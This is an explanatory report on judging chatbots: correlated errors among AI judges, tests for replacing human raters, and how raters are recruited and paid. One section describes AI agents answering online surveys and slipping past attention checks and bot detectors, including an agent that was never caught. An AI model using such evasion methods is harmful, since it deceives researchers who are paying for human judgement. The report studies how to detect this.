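Using a panel of different models seems like a natural way to offset the quirks of a single judge. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is right more often than not and voters make mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

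In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether AI judges make their mistakes independently. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

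For each judge, Kohli made a list of 1,000 entries, with 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Nine judges form 36 pairs. The correlation between two judges' lists is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items, and the average over the 36 pairs was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this average, r, and the number of judges, k, into a number of independent votes:

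effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Averaging k independent votes divides their variance by k, while averaging correlated votes reduces it by less. The effective number is the number of independent votes that would reduce the variance by the same amount. It equals 9 when r is 0, and 1 when r is 1. As the panel grows, it approaches 1/r, here about 2.6, so even a hundred judges with the same correlation would reduce the variance by less than three independent judges would.

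Kohli repeated the experiment on three other tests, including AlphaNLI, where judges choose the more plausible of two hypotheses, and RewardBench, where they choose the better of two chatbot answers.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
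| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tests and nearly tied with it on the fourth, but a developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best. Even when all nine judges gave the same label on the first test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Using judges from different companies did not help much, since the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike.

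Some items are hard, and even independent judges would tend to fail on the same ones. To check how much this mattered, Kohli shuffled each judge's mistakes among items on which people had disagreed about equally. The average correlation between judges' mistakes fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the original correlation.

The human majority may sometimes have been wrong, which is harder to rule out. If 45 people out of 100 choose "neither" and 40 choose "contradicts", then "contradicts" is a defensible answer, yet if all nine models give it, Kohli's method counts nine shared mistakes. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still provided only 2.67 effective votes. Human raters are not fully independent either, but Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes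 on the three tests with human labels, about twice as many as the nine models provide.

### Research proposals

TASTE tests whether AI judges can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least 2 points apart, and they used that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

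The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would get 77%. To get this estimate, they checked which proposal in each pair scored higher with researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. The figure was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. These figures are rough because, with 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

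Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, well below chance. In those pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues attribute such failures to the models' tendency to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

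The 77% figure makes the human standard look stronger than it is, because TASTE compares models with people on the clearest cases, where people perform best. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so on an ordinary pair of proposals a second researcher would have agreed with the first barely more often than chance.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were at the frontier on general benchmarks for AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE.

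*SoundnessBench* (2026) tested a related skill, whether models can spot research proposals that experts consider unsound. With a standard prompt, the open model Llama 3.3 caught only 5.4% of the unsound proposals and approved every sound one. A prompt that demanded harsher judgement raised the share it caught to 55.6% but lowered its approval of sound proposals to 74.4%. Because the same model can give such different results, reports of an AI judge's performance need to include its prompt.

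### The Alternative Annotator Test

A developer cannot tell from an agreement rate of 66% whether an AI judge is good enough to replace human raters on a given task. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test with a yes-or-no result, which requires at least three human raters and a sample of 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the AI or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters.

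Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and an AI judge have each chosen between two answers to the same 100 questions. The first comparison is between Chloe and the AI, based on how well each matches Ana and Ben. If Ana, Ben and the AI choose answer A on a question and Chloe chooses B, the AI wins that question because it matches both of the other raters and Chloe matches neither. Chloe wins only if all three people agree and the AI doesn't. Chloe and the AI draw if they make the same choice, or if Ana and Ben disagree, because Chloe and the AI then match one rater each.

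Say the AI wins 18 questions, Chloe wins 12 and they draw the other 70. Draws count for both sides, so the AI does at least as well as Chloe on 88% of questions and Chloe does at least as well as the AI on 82%. Chloe's lead is −6 points. The same procedure for Ana and Ben might give these results:

| Rater set aside | AI wins | Rater wins | Draws | Rater's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
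| Ana | 15 | 12 | 73 | −3 points | 0.007 |
| Ben | 4 | 12 | 84 | +8 points | 0.31 |
| Chloe | 18 | 12 | 70 | −6 points | 0.002 |

The p-values come from a t-test of whether the rater's lead is smaller than an allowance, ε, which reflects the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. This example uses 10. Chloe's lead of −6 points has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so it is 2.9 standard errors below the allowance, which would rarely happen by chance. After a correction for running three tests, the AI beats Ana and Chloe but not Ben, who was rarely alone in his opinion. The AI passes because it beat at least half of the raters.

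If Ana, Ben and Chloe were experts, the allowance ε would be 20 points, and the AI would beat Ben too with the same answers. The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more, which oddly means that a worse substitute can pass. That may be sensible for labelling a large dataset, but for a safety decision the developer should probably choose a smaller allowance.

The test also treats the other raters as the standard of truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal judge under their test is one that always predicts the majority's choice, shared biases included. (They offer a variant for subjective tasks that gives minority opinions more weight.)

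Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some style of prompt. With a plain prompt, all six failed on MT-Bench, where the task is to compare two chatbot conversations, and on a set of summary ratings. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of experts 68% of the time but did not beat any of the three experts. Each expert had judged only about 82 items, so a larger sample might have given a different result.

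Few large projects have the same people rate every item, and *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require it. The test draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the AI's rating, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 items are often enough. In experiments with 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

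### Correcting many AI ratings with a few human ones

A judge that fails these tests can still save work. Often a developer doesn't need a correct verdict on every answer, only the average quality of all of them. In that case people can rate a random subsample, and the developer can use the difference between their ratings and the AI's to correct the overall average:

estimate = mean AI score on all items + mean of (human score − AI score) on the checked items

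Suppose an AI judge scores 2,000 answers and gives them an average of 7.4 out of 10. Experts then rate 100 of these, chosen at random, and their average is 6.9. The AI's average on the same 100 was 7.6, which is 0.7 higher than the experts', so the estimate for all 2,000 is 7.4 − 0.7 = 6.7. Without the AI, the developer would have reported 6.9. The estimate is 0.2 lower because the 100 answers were slightly better than the rest, judging by the AI's scores.

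This works even if the AI is far too generous, provided that chance decides which answers people check. A poor judge only makes the estimate less precise, because its gap from the human score varies more from one answer to the next. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses this to calculate how many human ratings a study still needs. Rearranged, Kim's formula is:

n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

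Here n is the number of human ratings needed alongside N AI ratings, and n* is the number needed without AI ratings. R² is the square of the correlation between human and AI ratings. In Kim's example, n* is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.7, so 65 human ratings give the same precision as 200 would without the AI. Adding more AI ratings has little effect, because n cannot fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

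An R² of 0.7 means a correlation of about 0.84, and AI judges often do worse. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores for summaries had a correlation of 0.54 with human scores. With that judge, a study like Kim's would need about 146 human ratings instead of 200. For star ratings of restaurant reviews, the correlation was 0.80, and the study would need 77. The formula assumes that the developer has rescaled the AI's scores to predict the human scores as well as possible. Without rescaling, the AI's scores can save fewer human ratings.

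Researchers have to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if they overestimate it, the main study will include too few people. R² can also vary widely within one project. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It makes sense to assign more human raters to the aspects where the AI is weak. With 500 items at an R² of 0.8 and 500 at 0.3, the most efficient design uses 33 human ratings on the first group and 61 on the second. The savings are modest, however. Even with a very large difference between the groups, this approach needed at most 12.9% fewer human ratings than spreading them evenly.

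According to Kohli, Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that no correction of this kind can cut the number of human ratings needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. If this applies to ratings like Kim's, a study that would have needed 200 human ratings still needs at least 100. Reducing that to 65 would require a judge more capable than the model, which a developer testing its strongest model usually doesn't have.

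## How raters are recruited, checked and paid

Whether a developer needs a hundred human ratings or a hundred thousand, someone has to find the people. OpenAI and Anthropic both use outside companies for this. Such companies run open marketplaces, research panels, managed labelling firms and expert networks. (Some public leaderboards rely on unpaid volunteers instead.)

### Where the raters come from

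On an open marketplace, anyone can post a small task and almost anyone can take it. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and once connected more than 500,000 workers with tasks, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* (2026). Workers tagged images, transcribed recordings and answered surveys for a few cents at a time, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Customers saw the work directly and had 30 days to approve or reject it before Amazon approved it automatically. The marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Amazon showed advance notice of the closure to only a fraction of workers, and many heard the news from one another, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mechanical Turk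 Is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026).

A research panel such as Prolific admits people individually, keeps a lasting profile of each and lets customers choose whom to invite. The customer usually hosts the task on its own website, sets the pay and sees every answer. Prolific advertises more than 300,000 active participants, while its chief executive gave a figure of more than 200,000 in May 2026 (Bradley, *The AI agent debate in online research*, 2026). Both figures come from the company, and they may differ because the panel has grown since or because they count different things.

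Managed labelling firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI sell finished data. The customer describes what it wants, and the firm recruits the raters, trains them, assigns the items and reviews the results. OpenAI found some of its 40 InstructGPT raters through Scale AI. Customers of these firms may know very little about the people who gave the ratings.

Expert networks recruit professionals by the project. Mercor, the most prominent, began in 2023 as a recruitment site that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies. It changed its business when AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data. People who join these networks include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees earning extra money in the evenings and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

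These categories overlap. Surge AI advertises lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court, and experts make up 30% of Prolific's participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The firms' figures are also hard to compare. Mercor counts about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with a college degree, master's or doctorate, a definition that covers both recent graduates and professors.

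### From sign-up to the first payment

Applicants to Prolific start on a waiting list and later have to prove their identity. Sinha (2025) reports in *Prolific in 2025* that applicants go through more than 50 identity and behavioural checks, and that 55% pass. The other 45% presumably include both fraudsters and honest people who gave up or had trouble with their documents. Prolific occasionally asks participants it has accepted for a video selfie, to make sure they haven't handed their account to somebody else.

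Amira then answers questions about her age, education, work and other details. Customers can pick participants using more than 300 filters, many of which rely on what participants report about themselves. For specialist medical work, Prolific also tests skills and checks credentials. It tests general raters on skills such as checking facts and comparing chains of reasoning, and by December 2025 it had more than 11,000 specialists of this kind.

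Her profile determines which tasks she can take. Say a developer wants 300 raters, with 60 in each of five age bands. This is a stratified sample, and the panel fills it with quotas. Once 60 people in Amira's age band have taken part, the study closes to her, even if the developer is still waiting for raters over 65. Prolific lets a customer define up to 120 groups. If the developer used all 120, a sample of 300 would have two or three people in each, far too few for the developer to draw conclusions about any single group.

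If a study still has a place, a rater compares chatbot answers and submits their choices. The developer can approve the work, which gets the rater paid, or reject it for carelessness. A rejection can also hurt the rater later, because customers can filter participants by their record on earlier studies.

Workers join expert networks by a quite different route. Josh Dzieza followed several of them through it for The Verge and New York Magazine in *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, which is quoted in Almost Social (2026) and appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had lost content marketing work to AI. A LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer called Melvin asked her to turn on her camera. She thought it was a scam and closed the page. Some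 weeks later, still out of work, she did the interview, and Melvin asked specific questions about her CV.

The offer came a few weeks later. Katya had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a chat channel where several hundred people were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed rubric for grading other answers. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers never named the company that would use the data, calling it only "the client".

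### Catching careless raters

Raters who pass the entry checks may still not read the answers. The simplest safeguard is the attention check, an instruction hidden among the questions, such as "please select 'strongly agree'". A consistency check asks the same thing twice in different ways. For example, a rater who says early on that they like working in teams should not later mark "I prefer to work alone" as true.

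Honest people fail these checks surprisingly often. In a Prolific test reported in *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), 125 participants with excellent records passed the attention checks 86% of the time and the consistency checks 85% of the time. A customer who rejects everyone who fails a single check will lose many good raters.

Large labelling projects can also include items with known answers. Suppose a firm puts ten into a rater's work and removes anyone who gets fewer than eight right. A careful rater who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of failing, while someone choosing at random between two answers has a 5% chance of passing. With 20 such items and a pass mark of 15, those chances fall to about 1% and 2%, but the firm pays for 20 ratings from which it learns nothing new about the models.

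Questions with known answers are better for checking raters on factual work than on matters of taste. To use such checks in pairwise comparisons, a firm has to pick pairs in which one response is obviously worse, perhaps because it is off topic. These pairs catch raters who click without reading, but they don't show whether a rater can choose well between two good responses, which is the harder and more valuable part of the job.

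Firms can also give the same item to several raters and look for people who keep disagreeing with the rest, but removing them risks excluding people whose preferences differ from the majority's. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer detailed answers and 30 prefer short ones. A rule that removes frequent dissenters will remove many of the 30. Agreement among the remaining raters will rise, but the data will underrepresent a preference the reward model was meant to learn.

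Raters are also often removed for finishing too quickly. Prolific can automatically reject exceptionally fast submissions and replace them with new participants. The HUMAINE study monitored its participants live.

Unusable responses raise the real price of a rating. If a response costs $2 but only one in ten is usable, each usable response costs $20. Bradley reports on a comparison that Prolific ran with outside researchers, in which a respondent who met a 90% quality threshold cost $8.26 on panels that recruit their own members and $74.43 on marketplaces that pass on respondents from elsewhere. Prolific recruits its own members, so it benefits from this comparison, and the size of the gap depends on how the team defined quality.

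### Raters who ask a chatbot

Most of these checks date from a time when the main worry was bored raters. A rater can now paste the item into a chatbot and copy out a careful, attentive reply. The developer then pays for a human judgement but gets an AI's, including the mistakes that AI judges share.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) gave the first well-known estimate of how many crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. The researchers asked MTurk workers to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise AI text to estimate that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model.

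A larger team repeated the task on Prolific that July and again estimated that about a third of 168 participants had used a language model (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). In a second experiment with 720 people, the estimate was 28% when the team did nothing to discourage AI use. It fell to 16% when the team directly asked people not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Only 11 of the 31 participants whose answers showed near-certain signs of AI use admitted it when asked afterwards.

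The AI-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords (40% against 31%), which is one measure of quality, but they were also more alike. That similarity is a serious problem for a customer who wants to know how people differ, though not for one who only wants good summaries. The direct request also had a drawback, because participants who wrote their own summaries after reading it kept fewer keywords than others did.

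These figures are more than three years old, and summarising a medical abstract is a chore that people readily hand to a chatbot. AI saves less effort when a rater only has to click on answer A or B, but writing a rubric or an ideal answer is much more like summarising. More recent evidence suggests that the habit has lasted. A review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported AI use at close to one third in crowd work that involves a lot of text. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying can be innocent, but many of the answers read like AI text, including one in which the writer claimed not to feel confusion "in the same way humans do".

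### AI agents in the panels

An AI agent can also complete a whole study by itself. In November 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, described one in the journal PNAS that gave coherent answers, passed nearly all the commonly used checks and could shift a survey's results. He called this a potential existential threat to online survey research.

Westwood's study demonstrated an ability but did not measure how often anyone uses it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a panel that tracks each member's devices and behaviour for months. They also complain that nobody could check the central claims because Westwood withheld the code. PNAS rejected the reply. Andrew Gordon, one of its five authors, works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

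Gordon also ran Prolific's own test of detection methods, published in February 2026. Five AI agents each took a survey 25 times, and 125 people took it too.

| Method | AI agents caught | Humans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Questions that people should not be able to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Qualtrics' reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
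| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% |

The traditional checks are almost useless against agents, which follow simple instructions well. Prolific's own check made no mistakes in 125 attempts, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, and agents unlike these five might evade it more often. Prolific has a separate check for people who paste in chatbot answers. It wrongly flags 0.6% of honest answers, and 98.7% of its flags are correct, but neither number measures how many AI-written answers it misses.

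When Prolific then used its bot check in the field, the team found signs of AI in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and in about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The flagged responses were poor and inconsistent, while three chatbots tested on the same survey beat humans on nearly every measure. Gordon concluded that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts. But the check may have caught the clumsy programs and missed the good ones.

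Westwood had declined an invitation to join the study, and pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers examine its check. Each side accused the other of keeping a crucial tool secret. The secrecy is understandable, because publishing either tool would help fraudsters, but it left customers with little evidence for judging who was right.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (October 2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, with research assistants present. Five of the tests distinguished agents from people well. Every agent that ran from simple instructions failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the people. The team then gave the survey to participants from seven platforms.

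| Where respondents came from | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The 6% who failed on Prolific were 12 people, and about five would have failed even if everyone had been human, so the difference from the in-person group could be chance. MTurk's 41% failure rate is too high to be chance, and it distorted the results. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant without the flagged responses.

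The tests did not catch all AI use. When a person helped an agent called Atlas through the survey, a third of the attempts passed. An expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that the team never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. Zhang and colleagues consider this too slow and expensive to attract fraudsters. That reassurance applies much less to rubric-writing that takes hours and pays by the hour. The tests may also miss people who only use AI to improve their own answers.

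CloudResearch reports that the rate of AI agents on its own systems is less than 0.1%, far lower than the 10.8% found on its Connect panel. The higher figure may include people who pasted text or looked up answers, but the gap is large enough that a customer should not rely on the company's figure alone. In its own test of more than 500 agent responses and more than 500 human ones, CloudResearch caught every agent and wrongly flagged less than 1% of the people. It has also set up a $50,000 contest, repeated every three months, in which researchers at MIT mix 500 people with 500 agents and publish how well detection tools tell them apart. If nobody wins the prize, that would be only modest evidence of safety, because anyone who makes money from undetected agents has a good reason not to enter.

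Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises customers credits worth twice the cost of any AI submission that Prolific's own bot check flags, for eligible studies published after 31 March 2026. The customer receives nothing if an agent gets past the check, so the guarantee is not evidence of how many do.

Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* acknowledges that flags are sometimes wrong and advises people who lose a payment to message the researcher. Some flagged participants are also temporarily banned from studies, and the support team cannot shorten the ban. Prolific warns customers not to use the bot check in studies that require assistive technology, because the check may mistake people who use it for bots. A developer that uses the check in an ordinary study could therefore lose some disabled raters without noticing.

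### What the work pays

Prolific recommends paying at least £9 or $12 an hour and requires at least £6 or $8. The recommended minimum is no higher than the £9 an hour that Veselovsky and colleagues paid there in July 2023, more than three years ago. Specialists can earn many times as much. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertise, and Bloomberg, as cited by PYMNTS, reported on individual offers.

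| Work | Hourly rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Typical academic study | up to $10 | August 2026 |
| English-language AI training, lowest-paying platform | $12 | December 2026 |
| English-language AI training, highest-paying platform | $160 | December 2026 |
| Medicine and nursing, by platform | $37 to $180 | December 2026 |
| Law, by platform | $20 to $141 | December 2026 |
| Software engineer, individual offers | up to $120 | October 2026 |
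| Condensed matter physicist, individual offer | $170 | October 2026 |
| Civil rights attorney, individual offer | $400 | October 2026 |

Pay within a single field varies widely between platforms. Part of the difference comes from platforms hiring in different countries, but even for jobs open to Americans, the best-paying platform typically offers more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Few practitioners in Prolific's survey named cost as a difficulty, most likely because the buyers can afford the high rates.

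Mercor says it pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to a New York Times article by Lora Kelley that The Star published as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $930 a week each, on average. A contractor would earn this in 21 hours at the $45 an hour in Katya's advertisement, or in a little over two hours at $400 an hour. Most of Mercor's contractors must either earn far less per hour than the lawyers in the headlines or get very few hours.

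### Cancelled projects and monitoring software

Katya enjoyed her first project, but it stopped without warning after two days, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. The next offer arrived on a Sunday. She was due to sign the contract at 5.45 that evening and join an introductory video call at 6.30. She worked until she had to sleep. Managers on that project would announce new tasks half an hour ahead, and everybody in the channel would drop what they were doing to grab as many as they could before the tasks ran out. A worker on another project asked how long the tasks would last because they wanted to know "whether I can sleep or not".

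Her third project was nearly the same as her first, but she also had to find questions that the model got wrong, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers in the industry, and nearly all described growing demands, shrinking time limits and falling pay. People who couldn't keep up lost their place to new recruits. Workers who agreed to talk to a reporter may be unhappier than most, but their accounts are specific and consistent. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes similar complaints about Mercor, including intrusive surveillance.

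Mercor monitors its workers with a program called Insightful, which times them to the second and records what they do on their computers. Mercor may deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop cheating, meaning the use of AI. They have a point, because they sell verified human work. Cox reported that OpenAI's agencies have dismissed trainers for using AI.

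But pressure meant to prevent cheating can also cause it. Dzieza describes a retail specialist whose job was to find requests that chatbots failed. The time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and she began asking chatbots for help. A television writer called Chris followed the rules on AI but read instructions and finished tasks unpaid to avoid seeming slow. If someone at $45 an hour is paid for three and a half hours but still needs eight, the real rate is under $20. Unpaid work also gives the developer a false idea of how long tasks take.

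Secrecy makes it hard for workers to push back. Projects have code names, and a worker who discovers the client's identity is not allowed to tell even a colleague. One Mercor agreement lets people say only that they contribute expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. The developers presumably don't want rivals to learn what they are working on. Raters therefore judge answers without knowing what the product is or who will use it, even though the right tone for a children's tutor would be wrong for a legal assistant.

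Conditions on MTurk, the old open marketplace, were not obviously better. Workers there lost access to their accounts in a wave of suspensions over payment details. Computer Weekly found that the workers' group Turkopticon had collected 305 reports by early September of that year.

### Who accepts the terms

Pay and insecurity also influence whose judgement ends up in the data. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), written after a workshop on public feedback for AI, notes that a typical academic study offers up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states. That amount is worth far more in many other countries. The researchers at the workshop could not work out how this affects who takes part.

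Raters recruited to fill a demographic quota can still be unrepresentative of their group. A developer can insist on 60 raters over the age of 65, but all 60 will have signed up to a website and accepted the pay offered. If they are lonelier than other people over 65, or more comfortable with computers, reweighting by age will not correct for it. *Public opinion trends in American society* raises a related concern about survey panels, which depend on professional respondents who take many surveys and may differ from everyone else. A rater who has compared hundreds of chatbot answers may likewise come to notice different things than an ordinary user would.

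Job insecurity probably matters more than the hourly rate in determining which experts take this work. Someone between jobs can join a video call at 45 minutes' notice on a Sunday, but a surgeon with a full list of operations cannot, however good the pay. Several of the people in Dzieza's feature had lost work to AI. Futurism (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a motoring journalist who had lost his job in 2024 and a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor.

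How much this matters depends on the task. An unemployed physicist can check a derivation as well as an employed one. Ratings are more likely to be unreliable when the raters have been away from the job for a while and the question is about how a hospital ward runs this year or what a client will tolerate. A developer could test for such effects by offering the same comparisons at $10 and at $30 an hour, or with an hour's notice and with a week's, and checking whether the groups prefer the same model.

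## How many raters a reliable comparison needs

A developer with the budget for 1,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 1,000 answers, ten for each of 100 answers, or 100 for each of ten answers. Most researchers use one to five raters per item, according to *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a post by two Google scientists. Whether that is enough depends on why raters disagree and on what the developer wants to learn from the ratings.

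### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters, Dana and Eli, read the same 100 chatbot answers and mark each one as toxic or not toxic.

| | Eli: toxic | Eli: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana: toxic | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Dana: not toxic | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, but they would agree on some even if neither had read a word. Dana marks 60% as toxic and Eli 50%, so by chance both would choose "toxic" 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and "not toxic" 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). That makes 50% in total. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

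kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Dana and Eli, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If chance agreement between two answers is 50%, their kappa was about 0.45.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement if one label is rare. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog should breed. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18, because they said yes so often that chance alone would have produced 86% agreement. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data to make yes and no about equally common, while keeping the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

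The low figure is still a useful warning, because only one dog got a "no" from both vets, while seven got a "no" from just one. Safety tests often have the same problem, since most answers are harmless and the developer cares most about the few that aren't. It also occurs in tests of chatbots that answer from documents. In *ragR* (2026), two raters agreed on at least 95% of items on every measure, but kappa fell as low as 0.60 where nearly all the statements had the same label.

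Raters disagree for different reasons, which kappa does not distinguish. Careless raters also disagree with themselves, which consistency checks can reveal. If the instructions are unclear, for example about whether quoting an insult counts as toxic, clarifying them should raise agreement. But two attentive raters who understand the question can still differ over whether a joke about religion is offensive, and training them to agree would hide a real difference of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that attributes most disagreement on individual items to ambiguity or differences in perspective, not to noise.

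### What a majority vote discards

If 6 out of 10 raters find one comment toxic and 9 out of 10 find another toxic, a majority vote gives both comments the same label. A model that rates both as equally certain to be toxic then gets the same score as one that rates the first as borderline.

The loss can be worse in training. For the pair of answers that splits raters 73 to 27, a reward model trained on the individual votes settles on a gap of 1 between the two scores. If the developer replaces the votes with the majority's choice, A wins every time, and training keeps pushing the scores apart as though nobody preferred B.

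A small panel's majority may not match the population's. Suppose 60% of a population finds a comment toxic and the developer picks three raters at random. The chance that all three find it toxic is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The panel therefore reaches the population's majority view about 65% of the time. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

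| Share of population holding the view | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 90% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

When opinion is split 60 to 40, using three raters instead of one raises the chance of identifying the majority view by only five percentage points, and reaching 95% takes about 65 raters. When 90% of people agree, three raters are enough.

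*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests sending extra raters only to the divisive items. That would make sense, but it is hard to know in advance which items those are. The paper's predictions correlated only moderately with actual disagreement, and its models often underestimated disagreement on items that split raters into opposing camps, which need extra raters most.

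Some uses of ratings require far more raters than a majority vote does. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models to predict what share of people would choose each label for a pair of sentences. Three raters per item gave 81% of the improvement that a hundred gave in matching those shares, but only 51% of the improvement in ranking items by how divided people were. Even 20 raters gave only 89% of the improvement in ranking.

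### Small differences need many ratings

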